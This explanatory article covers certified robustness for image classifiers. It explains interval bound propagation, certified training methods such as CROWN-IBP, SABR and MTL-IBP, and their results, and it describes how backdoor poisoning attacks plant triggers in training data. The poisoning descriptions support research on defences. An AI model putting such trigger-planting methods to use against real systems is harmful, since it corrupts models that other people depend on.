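# Certified robustness, interval bound propagation and backdoor poisoning

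## Adversarial examples, backdoors and what a certificate states

A neural network that classifies images accurately can still fail when someone alters an image slightly. Research on certified robustness aims to rule out such failures by proof. A *certificate* is a proof that a classifier's prediction does not change under any alteration within a stated limit. The common method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper bound for every activation, layer by layer. Most networks designed to be certified are trained using IBP.

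Other attackers tamper with the network's training data. In a *backdoor attack*, the attacker adds examples containing a particular pattern, the *trigger*, to the training set, and the trained network behaves normally until the trigger appears in an input. Researchers disagree about whether the usual kind of certificate protects against this, and much of the disagreement is about what exactly the certificate proves.

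### Two attacks on one classifier

Networks that read handwritten digits are usually trained and tested on MNIST, a public collection of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. For such a network, θ denotes the weights, f(x; θ) the digit it predicts for an image x, and y the correct digit.

An attacker who uses an *adversarial example* leaves the weights alone. Starting from an image of an eight, say, the attacker looks for a nearby image x′ that the network reads as something else:

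‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and f(x′; θ) ≠ y

The expression on the left is the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is the *radius*, the limit on that change. With pixels scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and a radius of 0.1, a grey pixel of value 0.5 may take any value from 0.4 to 0.6, and a black pixel any value from 0 to 0.1. All 784 pixels may change at once, each by its own amount. Researchers call this set of images a ball, although its shape is a box. Even if each pixel could take only two values, the box would hold 2⁷⁸⁴ images, or roughly 10²³⁶, which is far too many to check one by one.

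A small radius limits how much each pixel can change, but not how many pixels can change. Many backdoor triggers change a few pixels by a large amount. Turning nine black pixels in one corner white alters little more than 1% of the image, but the new image is at distance 1 from the original, ten times the radius in the example.

The backdoor attacker acts twice. First the attacker changes the training set D into a poisoned set D′. The defender, who suspects nothing, runs the training procedure A and obtains the weights A(D′). Later the attacker presents an image with the trigger on it. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, describe such an attack by a function δ, which puts the trigger on an image, and a target class t. The attack succeeds if

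f(x; A(D′)) = y for clean images x, and f(δ(x); A(D′)) = t

*On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) illustrates this on MNIST. The training set contains ordinary digits with correct labels, plus digits that have a small mark in the bottom-right corner and are all labelled 7. The trained network classifies a clean four correctly but classifies the same four with the mark as a seven.

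A backdoored network stays accurate on clean images, which hides the attack. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who accepts a network only if its accuracy on held-out images reaches a target. They built a classifier of US street signs that classified a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed limit sign. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point, so a check on clean images would probably have missed the backdoor. They regard adversarial examples as bugs in honestly trained networks, whereas someone has to plant a backdoor.

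Their attacker was also unusually strong. The user outsources the training, so the attacker can change the learning rate or even set the weights by hand. Certified defences against poisoning assume a weaker attacker, who can alter only the training data. Xiang and colleagues point out that these defences require the defender to fully control the training process.

In *dirty-label* poisoning, the attacker also changes the labels of the poisoned examples, as with the marked five labelled 7. Anyone who looks at that image can see the mistake. In *clean-label* poisoning, the attacker marks only genuine sevens and leaves their labels correct. This is harder to notice, but Weng and colleagues observe that the trigger then has to be easier to learn in order to bias the network. The likely reason is that a marked seven already looks like a seven, so the network can classify it correctly without using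 the mark. Their own clean-label attack put a 3 × 3 pixel mark on 5% of the MNIST training images, all from the target class.

### What each certificate covers

A certificate against adversarial examples rules out the first attack for one image:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε: f(x′; θ) = y

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) set out to verify this property in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. The proof applies to one fixed set of weights θ and does not depend on where they came from.

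A guarantee against backdoors has to cover the training as well. Let T(D) be the set of all poisoned versions of D that the attacker could produce, and V(x) the set of all versions of x that the attacker could present at test time, including x with the trigger on it. The guarantee then reads:

for every D′ in T(D) and every x′ in V(x): f(x′; A(D′)) = y

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) uses essentially this formula. The test-time certificate differs in having no "for every D′". It holds for one set of weights, and its proof does not apply to the different weights that another training set would have produced.

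Lorenz and colleagues conclude that training for test-time certificates gives no defence or guarantee against training-time attacks. This is right about what has been proved, but it does not quite settle the practical question, because a test-time certificate remains true of the weights it was computed for, even if those weights came from poisoned data. If a backdoored network has a certificate at radius 0.1 for an image, a trigger that moves no pixel by more than 0.1 cannot change the prediction for that image. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) contains this argument in a few lines. However, the attacker influenced the weights, and so may also have affected how many images can be certified.

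A proof that covers every D′ but only the clean image x shows that poisoning cannot change the prediction for x, whereas a backdoor attacker wants to change the prediction for the triggered image x′. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) therefore insist in *Abstract Gradient Training* that a backdoor certificate is unsound unless its bounds include both the test-time trigger and the changes to the training data.

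Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, split the attacker's powers into four separate budgets: how many training examples the attacker may corrupt, how far the features of each may move, how far its label may move, and how far the test input may move. Their attacker may replace training examples but may not add or delete any. Such a list of permitted changes is a *threat model*, and for the attacks on the digit classifier it looks like this:

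| What the attacker may change | Adversarial example | Dirty-label backdoor | Clean-label backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 0 | up to a stated number | up to a stated number |
| Pixels of each of those examples | none | the trigger | the trigger |
| Label of each of those examples | no | yes | no |
| Pixels of the test image | up to ε each | the trigger | the trigger |

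With a zero in the first row, T(D) contains only D, and the backdoor formula reduces to the test-time formula for the weights A(D). Any larger number makes the problem much harder. An attacker who may relabel a single MNIST training image can produce 540,000 training sets, since each of the 60,000 images has nine wrong labels. With exactly two relabelled images the count is about 146 billion, and checking each one would take a full training run. Lorenz and colleagues add that training is a much longer computation than prediction, with many forward and backward passes instead of one forward pass, so any proof has to follow the attacker's influence through all of them.

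The formulas above require the correct label, but some authors use a weaker condition. Sosnin and colleagues call a prediction *certified correct* if no allowed poisoning can make it wrong, and *certified stable* if no allowed poisoning can change it, whether or not it is right. If the network reads a handwritten four as a nine under every allowed poisoning, that prediction is certified stable but not certified correct. Rose and Oprea define robustness as stability, so predictions reported as "robust" in two papers may not meet the same condition.

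### Accuracy and attack success

Papers in this field usually report up to three accuracies, each a share of the test images. *Standard accuracy* is the share that the network classifies correctly when the images are unperturbed. *Adversarial accuracy* is the share that it still classifies correctly under a given attack algorithm. *Certified accuracy* is the share for which a verifier proves that the network predicts the correct label throughout the ball.

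*Adversarial training* is the best-known way to raise adversarial accuracy. During training, an attack algorithm searches the ball around each image for a version with a high loss, and the network learns from that version. This does not prove that the network is robust, because the search may miss the worst image in the ball.

The usual search algorithm, projected gradient descent (PGD), can miss adversarial examples. It moves the pixels step by step in the direction that raises the loss and pulls them back whenever they leave the ball. Gowal and colleagues ran 200 steps of PGD with ten random restarts on a small network and an image of an eight, at a radius of 0.1. The network correctly classified the worst image PGD found, but an exhaustive search of the same ball found an image that the network classified as a two.

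Adversarial accuracy may therefore overstate a network's robustness, and certified accuracy may understate it, since a verifier can fail to prove something true. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in the survey *SoK*, describe attacks and verifiers as approaching the same quantity from opposite sides. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a network on MNIST with PGD at a radius of 0.1. Its standard accuracy was 99.47% and its adversarial accuracy 98.97%, but they put its certified accuracy at approximately zero because the verifier certified none of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds per image. That result does not measure how fragile the network is. Li and colleagues report that, on small networks, exact verification has confirmed high robustness after strong empirical training of this kind.

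The usual measure for backdoors is the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to the attacker's class. Weng and colleagues count only images wrongly assigned to that class, which matters on MNIST because about a tenth of the digits are already sevens. The three accuracies can't replace this measure because they describe clean test images and the balls around them, and a trigger that turns black pixels white moves an image far outside those balls.

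### What a failed proof means

To certify an image, a verifier checks its *margins*. The network gives every class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. The margin against a rival class is the correct class's score minus the rival's. If the smallest margin in the ball is positive for each of the nine rivals, the network classifies every image in the ball correctly.

A *sound* verifier declares a property true only if it is true, and a *complete* verifier confirms every property that is true. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), another survey, describes soundness as preventing missed violations and completeness as preventing false alarms. A verifier must be sound, because a certificate from an unsound one guarantees nothing. Whether to require completeness as well depends on how much computation it takes.

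A complete verifier determines exactly whether the smallest margin is positive. Li and colleagues note that this problem is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation, so no known algorithm solves it in reasonable time for every large network. *Incomplete* verifiers, such as IBP, compute a provable lower bound on the smallest margin instead. Suppose the smallest margin between eight and two is 0.4. A verifier that proves it is at least 0.1 has certified the image against that rival. A looser verifier may prove only that it is at least −0.3, and must then return "not verified" even though the network is robust there.

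Complete verifiers also fail in practice when they run out of time. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, used a looser method if it timed out, and counted the image as vulnerable if neither method produced an answer. Their published error rates may therefore overstate the true rates.

Some certificates are also sound only with high probability. *Randomised smoothing* replaces a classifier's single prediction with a majority vote over its predictions on many randomly noised copies of the input or, to defend against poisoning, over the predictions of classifiers trained on noised copies of the training set. A large enough majority yields a certificate whose chance of being wrong is below a limit chosen in advance, such as 0.1%.

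A certificate may be missing because an adversarial example exists, because the verifier's bounds were too loose, or because the verifier ran out of time. An adversarial example does not show that anyone has attacked the network, since honestly trained networks have them too. Similarly, if a verifier cannot certify a prediction for every D′ in T(D), some permitted poisoning might change that prediction, but this does not show whether the data in hand are poisoned.

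Detecting an attack is a separate task with its own guarantees. The detector of Xiang and colleagues examines a trained network without access to its training data, and is guaranteed to raise an alarm if the trigger is faint enough and works reliably enough under random noise. They see the two kinds of guarantee as complementary, since robustness certificates are meant to keep the network from learning the trigger, while their detector works best against backdoors that the network has learned well.

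## How interval bound propagation proves and trains robustness

Interval bound propagation (IBP) certifies an image when the lower bound it computes on the smallest margin is positive. The arithmetic is simple, but on an ordinary network the bound is often too loose to prove anything. IBP became useful once researchers trained networks on the bound. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev did this under the name "box domain". Gowal and colleagues later found a loss function and a training schedule that let IBP outperform more precise methods.

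### Bounds for each layer

A network alternates between *affine* layers and *activation functions*. An affine layer, such as a fully connected or convolutional layer, multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. The activation function then acts on each unit separately. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged.

IBP describes the possible inputs to each layer by a box with centre μ and half-widths r. For the first layer, the centre is the image itself and every half-width is ε. Any point in the box has the form μ + d, where no coordinate d_j is larger in size than r_j. For that point, unit i of an affine layer has the value

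Σ_j W_ij μ_j + b_i + Σ_j W_ij d_j

Only the last sum varies within the box. It is largest when every d_j has its full size r_j and the same sign as the weight W_ij, which makes the sum Σ_j |W_ij| r_j. Reversing all the signs gives the smallest value. The box for the layer's output therefore has

centre μ′ = Wμ + b and half-widths r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix W with a positive sign on every entry. The lower bounds are μ′ − r′ and the upper bounds μ′ + r′. A negative weight widens the output interval as much as a positive weight of the same size.

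Activation functions such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are easier to bound because they never decrease as their input grows. The smallest input gives the smallest output and the largest input gives the largest output, so IBP applies the function to the two ends of the interval. ReLU turns [−0.1, 0.3] into [0, 0.3], and [−0.4, −0.1] into the single value 0.

Each rule produces a box that contains every output the previous box allows. The box after the last layer therefore contains the outputs for every image in the ball, so the method is sound. The weights are fixed numbers in this proof, and a proof about training itself would also need intervals for the weights.

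The centre and half-width form takes two matrix multiplications per affine layer, one with W and one with |W|, while calculating directly from the lower and upper bounds takes four. Bounding the whole ball therefore takes about as much computation as classifying two images.

### From the last layer to the margin

The last affine layer computes the class scores, or *logits*. Subtracting the rival's upper bound from the correct class's lower bound gives a valid lower bound on the margin, but it can be looser than necessary because both scores depend on the same hidden units.

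Gowal and colleagues avoid the waste by merging the last layer with the margin. If h is the vector of final hidden activations, w_y and w_j are the weights for the correct class y and a rival j, and b_y and b_j are the corresponding constants, then

margin against j = (w_y − w_j)·h + (b_y − b_j)

The difference between the two scores is an affine function of h, so IBP can bound it in one step. Any part the two scores share cancels before IBP takes absolute values.

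### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network, invented for illustration, has two inputs, two hidden units and two classes:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

margin = h₁ − 0.5·h₂ + 0.1

At the input x = (0.6, 0.2), the hidden units have the values 0.4 and 0.3, so the margin is 0.35 and the classification is correct. Both hidden units add or subtract the two inputs with weights of size 1, so each has an interval of half-width 2ε. For two radii, the calculation runs as follows:

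| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.48 to 0.72 |
| x₂ | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.08 to 0.32 |
| h₁ | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.16 to 0.64 |
| h₂ | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.06 to 0.54 |
| IBP lower bound on the margin | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Exact smallest margin | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The IBP bound uses the smallest h₁ and the largest h₂. At ε = 0.1 the bound is 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.05, which is positive, so the input is certified. At ε = 0.12 it is 0.16 − 0.27 + 0.1 = −0.01, so IBP must return "not verified".

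The exact minimum is easy to find here because both hidden units stay positive throughout the box, so ReLU changes nothing. Substituting the hidden units into the margin gives 0.5·x₁ − 1.5·x₂ + 0.35, which is smallest when x₁ is as low and x₂ as high as the box allows. At ε = 0.12 the minimum is 0.11, so the network is robust at that radius even though the proof fails. At radius ε, the IBP bound is 0.35 − 3ε and the exact minimum is 0.35 − 2ε. IBP can therefore certify this input only for radii below about 0.117, although the network is robust for all radii below 0.175.

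The gap arises because IBP treats the hidden units as independent. At ε = 0.1, h₁ takes its lowest value, 0.2, only when x₁ is 0.5, and h₂ takes its highest value, 0.5, only when x₁ is 0.7. No input satisfies both conditions, but IBP keeps only an interval for each hidden unit, so it computes its bound from a combination of hidden values that cannot occur.

Merging the last layer tightens the bound on the margin, as the same network shows. Suppose the correct class's score is 2·h₁ + 0.1 and the rival's is h₁ + 0.5·h₂, which gives the same margin as before. At ε = 0.1, the correct score is at least 0.5 and the rival's is at most 0.85. Subtracting these bounds gives −0.35, whereas IBP obtains 0.05 after merging.

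### Why the error grows with depth

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) expresses the loss of precision in terms of the weight matrices. For two affine layers with no activation function between them, the exact half-widths of the output are |W₂W₁|ε, where ε is a vector with the radius in every coordinate. IBP computes |W₂||W₁|ε, which can be larger because it takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so effects with opposite signs cannot cancel.

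In the small network, x₁ affects the margin by +1 through h₁ and by −0.5 through h₂. The true combined effect is 0.5, but IBP adds the magnitudes and gets 1.5. The effects of x₂ are −1 and −0.5, which have the same sign, so IBP gets the correct magnitude of 1.5. The exact half-width of the margin is 2ε, and the IBP half-width is 3ε. Mao and Müller's team call the ratio of the exact half-width to the IBP half-width the *tightness*, which is two thirds here. A tightness of 1 means the bounds are exact.

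The error compounds from layer to layer. Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, illustrate this with a layer that rotates a square by 45 degrees. The square keeps its size, but the upright box enclosing it is √2 times as wide. After eight such layers, every point is back where it started, but the IBP box is 16 times as wide as the original square. For deep linear networks with random initial weights, Mao and Müller's team prove that tightness falls exponentially with depth and polynomially with width.

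ReLU adds its own error when its input interval includes both negative and positive values. Such a unit is *unstable*, since some images in the ball switch it on and others switch it off. If the input runs from −0.1 to 0.3, the IBP box allows an input of −0.1 with an output of 0.3, although the true output for −0.1 is 0. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) contrasts this box with the convex hull of the ReLU curve, a triangle that excludes that combination. Verifiers that use the triangle, or straight lines that bound it, are usually tighter than IBP but need more computation.

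### Training on the worst-case scores

To train a network with these bounds, Gowal and colleagues construct *worst-case logits*, in which the correct class gets the lowest score its interval allows and every other class gets its highest. As in the worked example, there may be no single image in the ball that produces all these scores. If the correct class still has the highest score, the network classifies every image in the ball correctly.

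The worst-case logits then go into the ordinary classification loss, the cross-entropy, which depends only on the margins:

loss = ln(1 + Σ_j exp(−margin against j))

Applying the formula to the margins of the unaltered image gives L_fit, which measures how well the network fits the data. Applying it to the IBP lower bounds gives L_spec, which measures how far the network is from meeting the specification, namely a correct answer throughout the ball. The training loss combines them with a weight κ between 0 and 1:

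L = κ·L_fit + (1 − κ)·L_spec

In the small network at ε = 0.1, the margin of 0.35 gives L_fit ≈ 0.533 and the IBP bound of 0.05 gives L_spec ≈ 0.668. With κ = 1/2, the training loss is about 0.601. The true worst-case margin of 0.15 gives a loss of about 0.621, and L_spec cannot be lower than that.

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with adversarial training, which reduces the loss only on the images that PGD finds. Reducing L_spec lowers an upper bound on the training example's worst-case loss. Each test image still needs its own proof after training.

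The loss also treats every training label as correct. If an attacker puts a marked five labelled 7 into the training set, L_spec trains the network to classify every image in the ball around that five as a 7.

### Raising the radius gradually

Training on L_spec at the full radius from the beginning does not work. When Gowal and colleagues tried it on MNIST at a radius of 0.4, no network exceeded 11.35% accuracy. Exactly 11.35% of the MNIST test images are ones, so these networks probably classified every image as a one. A plausible reason is that an untrained network's intervals are very wide, and the quickest way to shrink them is to ignore the input.

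To fix this, they changed ε and κ slowly. Training begins with ε = 0, so the box is a single point and L_spec equals L_fit, and with κ = 1, so the loss is the ordinary one. After a warm-up period, ε rises linearly to its final value while κ falls to 1/2 or 0, whichever gave the better result. On MNIST, the warm-up took 2,000 of the 60,000 training steps, and changing ε and κ took another 10,000. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, changing them took half of the 100,000 steps.

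The final training radius can be larger than the radius at which the network will be certified. The best MNIST network at a test radius of 0.1 was trained at 0.2, and the best at 0.3 was trained at 0.4. Gowal and colleagues found that training at the larger radius produced robust networks that generalised better to new images.

The schedule for increasing ε strongly affects whether training converges. On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, Morawiecki and colleagues raised ε 2.5 times as fast as the original schedule, and a small network failed to converge. They found that the widths of the intervals in the hidden layers stabilized in successful runs but not in the failed one. Zhang and colleagues also report that training on IBP bounds alone often diverges.

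The other two refinements, merging the last layer and using a cross-entropy loss, made less difference. With the schedule in place, Gowal and colleagues measured the error that IBP could not rule out on MNIST at a radius of 0.4, taking the median of ten runs. For their small network, the error was 30.09% with a simpler loss and no merging, 26.21% with merging alone, and 24.94% with both refinements. For their large network, the cross-entropy loss still helped, but adding merging to it reduced the error only from 16.39% to 16.33%.

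### How training tightens the bounds

IBP training can lower L_spec by increasing the network's real margins or by changing the weights so that IBP loses less precision. The small network shows that IBP can lose less precision even when the real margins don't increase. Suppose training replaces the second hidden unit with ReLU(x₂ + 0.1). At x = (0.6, 0.2) the unit still has the value 0.3 and the margin is still 0.35. But x₁ now affects the margin only through h₁, so its effects no longer cancel, and at ε = 0.12 the IBP bound and the exact minimum are both 0.05. The input now has a certificate at this radius, although its true smallest margin has fallen from 0.11 to 0.05.

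Mao and Müller's team work out when this kind of exactness holds for every box. In a two-layer linear network, all paths from a given input to a given output must have effects of the same sign. With ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, this requirement means that at most 19 of the 100 overall effects can have a freely chosen sign. They prove that IBP training increases tightness in linear networks, and they observe the same in ReLU networks, where tightness comes close to 1. Adversarial training barely increases it. They conclude that IBP-based training increases certified robustness but reduces standard accuracy, and that high tightness is not generally necessary for a network to be robust.

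Many units also stop responding during IBP training. If the upper bound of a unit's input is zero or less, ReLU outputs zero for every image in the ball, so the unit's output interval has zero width. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that most units end up in this state, and they suspect that it limits what the network can represent. Gowal and colleagues saw very sparse filters in the first layer of their networks and drew a similar conclusion, so they recommend larger networks.

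A network trained with IBP may be hard for other verifiers to certify. Zhang and colleagues tested IBP-trained MNIST networks with CROWN, a verifier that bounds each unit by linear functions of the input and is normally much tighter than IBP. At a radius of 0.3, IBP failed to certify 10.68% of the test images, while CROWN failed to certify 65.26%. Lyu and colleagues traced CROWN's poor result to the lines it uses to bound each ReLU. They proved that CROWN is always tighter than IBP when these lines are chosen better, so the result reflects CROWN's settings rather than a hidden weakness in the networks.

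### What a training step costs

The main practical argument for IBP is that its bounds are quick to compute. Gowal and colleagues timed one pass through the MNIST training set with their small network on a single graphics card. Standard training took 1.5 seconds, IBP took 3.5 seconds, and adversarial training with seven PGD steps took 8.5 seconds. A method by Wong and colleagues, which uses a tighter linear relaxation, took two minutes.

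IBP training still takes a lot of computation in total, because it needs many passes through the training set. The CIFAR-10 networks took 3,200 passes on 32 of Google's tensor processing units. A run of 350 passes with smaller batches had a verified error of 71.70% at the largest radius, compared with 67.96% for the full run. Morawiecki and colleagues add that finding a schedule that works for each new data set takes repeated experiments.

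### The results of 2018

Gowal and colleagues reported *verified error*, which is 100% minus the certified accuracy. Image files store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 allows each colour value to move by eight steps, or about 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1. These were the main results, beside the lowest earlier figures that the team used for comparison:

| Data set and radius | Error on unaltered images | Error under PGD | Verified error | Earlier verified error |
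|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% | 3.67% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% | 19.32% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% | 78.22% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% | none |

On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, IBP's true worst-case error is between 6.12%, the error under PGD attack, and 8.05%, the verified error. IBP did best at large radii, but at a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the older method of Wong and colleagues had a lower verified error.

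ImageNet has 1,000 classes of photographs, so a network that always gives the same answer would have a verified error of 99.9%. The team's verified error of 93.87% means that they certified about 6% of the images, at a radius of one brightness step. They presented this as the first meaningful certificate on ImageNet for this kind of perturbation, and acknowledged that the accuracy was poor compared with that of ordinary networks.

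The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures come from the exact solver, with its ten-minute limit and looser fallback. The solver used *mixed-integer programming*, which describes the network with linear equations and inequalities and an on-or-off variable for every unstable ReLU. In the worst case it has to try every combination of these variables. Gowal and colleagues chose it because a network trained with one bounding method can often be certified only by that method, so comparing networks by their IBP bounds would be unfair to those trained with other methods. The time limit had little effect on at least one comparison. For a small MNIST network trained by Wong's method, 58 of the 10,000 images timed out at a radius of 0.3, so the verified error was at most 0.58 percentage points too high. The solver was too slow for ImageNet, so that figure comes from IBP bounds alone.

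Running both verifiers also showed how closely the trained networks had adapted to IBP. IBP alone gave nearly the same verified error as the solver on MNIST at 0.3 (8.21% against 8.05%) and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (68.44% against 67.96%). The gap was much wider on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where IBP gave 55.88% and the solver gave 49.98%. This fits the finding by Mao and Müller's team that the size of the boxes used in training largely determines how tight the bounds become.

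### Whether the CIFAR-10 figure holds up

The CTBENCH reruns support the original MNIST result at a radius of 0.1. Using a later version of IBP training, Mao and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 98.26%, or a verified error of 1.74%, compared with the original 2.23%.

The CIFAR-10 figure at 8/255 is more doubtful. Zhang and colleagues, who include Gowal and Robert Stanforth from the 2018 team, report that the network needed an additional loss on PGD adversarial examples to reach a 68.44% error under IBP. Without that loss, the error was 73.52% under IBP and 72.91% with the solver. The loss Gowal and colleagues published contains only L_fit and L_spec, so anyone following the published method should expect an error of about 73%.

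Morawiecki and colleagues obtained different numbers from their own implementation, which they say used the original settings. Their large network had a verified error of 65.89%, better than the original. Their medium network had a verified error of 100%, meaning no certificates, although it misclassified only 18.88% of the unaltered images. It is hard to know how much weight to give these numbers, because some of the MNIST figures in the same comparison match the 2018 results to the last digit, so part of the comparison may repeat published values.

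Tuning may explain some of the spread. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that researchers had often undertuned IBP-based methods, and that searching the settings systematically produced better networks. One rerun that falls short of a published figure is therefore weak evidence against it. But the missing PGD loss is a specific explanation, and it comes from a paper that two of the original researchers co-wrote.

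The corrected error of 72.91% is still below the 78.22% of Wong and colleagues, but only slightly below the 73.33% that Dvijotham and colleagues had reported at a marginally smaller radius, using a method that trains a second network to compute the bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the published form of IBP training therefore roughly matched the best earlier result while using much simpler bounds. The larger improvement depended on adding adversarial training.

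## What certified training achieves now and what it costs

Combining IBP with adversarial examples improved the 2018 result on CIFAR-10 and has since become the standard approach to certified training. The best ReLU networks now certify about 65% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 2/255, up from 50% in 2018. At 8/255 they certify about 35%, up from 32%. These networks misclassify many more unaltered images than ordinary networks do. All the leading methods still use IBP bounds in training, even though much tighter bounds exist.

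### Why loose bounds train better networks

Training on tighter bounds has usually produced networks with lower certified accuracy, even though a tighter bound is closer to the true worst-case loss. Jovanović and colleagues, in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), attribute this to the shape of the loss. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss near the current weights. This works badly if the loss is *discontinuous*, meaning that it jumps when the weights change slightly, or so *sensitive* to the weights that the best direction changes within a single step.

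Such jumps arise in CROWN, the verifier that bounds each ReLU by straight lines, because it chooses the lower line for an unstable unit according to the interval of the unit's input. If the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.11, CROWN uses the line "output equals input", which gives a lower bound of −0.10. If a training step shifts the interval to between −0.11 and 0.10, CROWN switches to the line "output equals zero", and the bound jumps to 0. IBP gives a lower bound of 0 in both cases, and its bounds cannot jump because its formulas contain only sums, products, absolute values and ReLUs.

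Jovanović and colleagues measured the continuity and sensitivity of the loss on an MNIST network with ordinary training, and again during certified training with each kind of bound. On the ordinary network, CROWN had more discontinuities than the other methods, which they attribute to its switching lower line. DeepZ, another tight method, has a continuous loss, but that loss was highly sensitive from very early in training. They think this is why DeepZ trains worse than its tightness would suggest.

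These measurements show that rough losses and poor training occur together, but not that one causes the other. A more direct test is to smooth the loss and see whether tight bounds then train better. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) does this by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. With smoothing, tight bounds beat the best existing methods on the same architecture in many settings, so roughness was probably a large part of the problem. However, IBP still leads. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues, who all worked on the smoothing method too, still call IBP's box approximation the most effective one for training.

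Mao and Müller's team found that training on IBP bounds makes them tighter, so their initial looseness also matters less by the end of training.

### CROWN-IBP

Zhang and colleagues combined the two kinds of bound in CROWN-IBP (2019). It uses IBP for the hidden layers and CROWN only for the final margins, because running CROWN on every layer would make training too slow. If m_IBP and m_CROWN are the two lower bounds on the margins, and ℓ is the cross-entropy as a function of the margins, the loss is

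L = κ·L_fit + (1 − κ)·ℓ((1 − β)·m_IBP + β·m_CROWN)

The weight β usually starts at 1 and falls as the radius rises, so the tighter bound stabilises early training and the method shifts to IBP later. Bounding the margin against each incorrect class separately takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, so later versions bound the loss directly in one calculation.

Whether the tighter bound helps depends on the radius. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned both methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one CROWN-IBP network reached a standard accuracy of 76.78% and a certified accuracy of 59.86%, compared with 71.40% and 55.54% for plain IBP. High certified accuracy required a fairly high final β at that radius but a final β near zero at 8/255, which turns CROWN-IBP into plain IBP by the end of training.

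### Mixing bounds with attacks

The IBP loss overestimates the true worst-case loss and the adversarial loss may underestimate it, so several newer methods aim for a loss between the two.

SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in *Certified Training* (2022), applies IBP to a small box inside the ball. PGD first searches the ball for an image with a high loss, x_adv. SABR then places a box of radius λε around that image, where λ is between 0 and 1, and moves the box inwards if it would stick out of the ball. The loss is

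L = ℓ(m_IBP, computed on the small box)

SABR is equivalent to IBP training when λ = 1 and to adversarial training when λ = 0. Narrower intervals lose less precision as they pass through the layers, so SABR constrains the network less than full IBP does.

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, by De Palma and colleagues (2023), covers two simpler ways to mix attacks and bounds. CC-IBP mixes the margins before calculating the loss, and MTL-IBP calculates two losses and mixes those:

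CC-IBP: L = ℓ((1 − α)·m(x_adv) + α·m_IBP)

MTL-IBP: L = (1 − α)·ℓ(m(x_adv)) + α·ℓ(m_IBP)

Here m(x_adv) contains the margins at the image PGD found, and m_IBP contains the bounds on the margins over the whole ball. The team calls a loss *expressive* if it goes continuously from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss, without decreasing, as α rises from 0 to 1. SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP are all expressive. The team also proves that for a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the CC-IBP loss never exceeds the MTL-IBP loss at the same α.

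The small network from the previous section shows how close the three are. At x = (0.6, 0.2) and ε = 0.12, the worst input is (0.48, 0.32), with a margin of 0.11, while the IBP bound is −0.01. With λ = 0.25, the small box has radius 0.03, so SABR moves its centre to (0.51, 0.29) to keep it inside the ball. IBP then gives a bound of 0.08 on the small box. Setting α = 0.25 for the other two methods gives:

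| Training method | Margin or bound in the loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.11 | 0.6397 |
| SABR | 0.08 | 0.6539 |
| CC-IBP | 0.08 | 0.6539 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.11 and −0.01 | 0.6543 |
| IBP | −0.01 | 0.6982 |

In a larger network, PGD may miss the worst image, and the three mixed losses can then be lower than the true worst-case loss. This doesn't weaken any certificate, because a sound verifier still has to check the trained network.

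TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, so that IBP's overestimate and PGD's underestimate partly cancel. Its variant STAPS starts from SABR's small box. In the CTBENCH reruns on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues certified 64.21% of the images with STAPS, 63.61% with SABR and 64.41% with MTL-IBP, so the choice among these methods made little difference.

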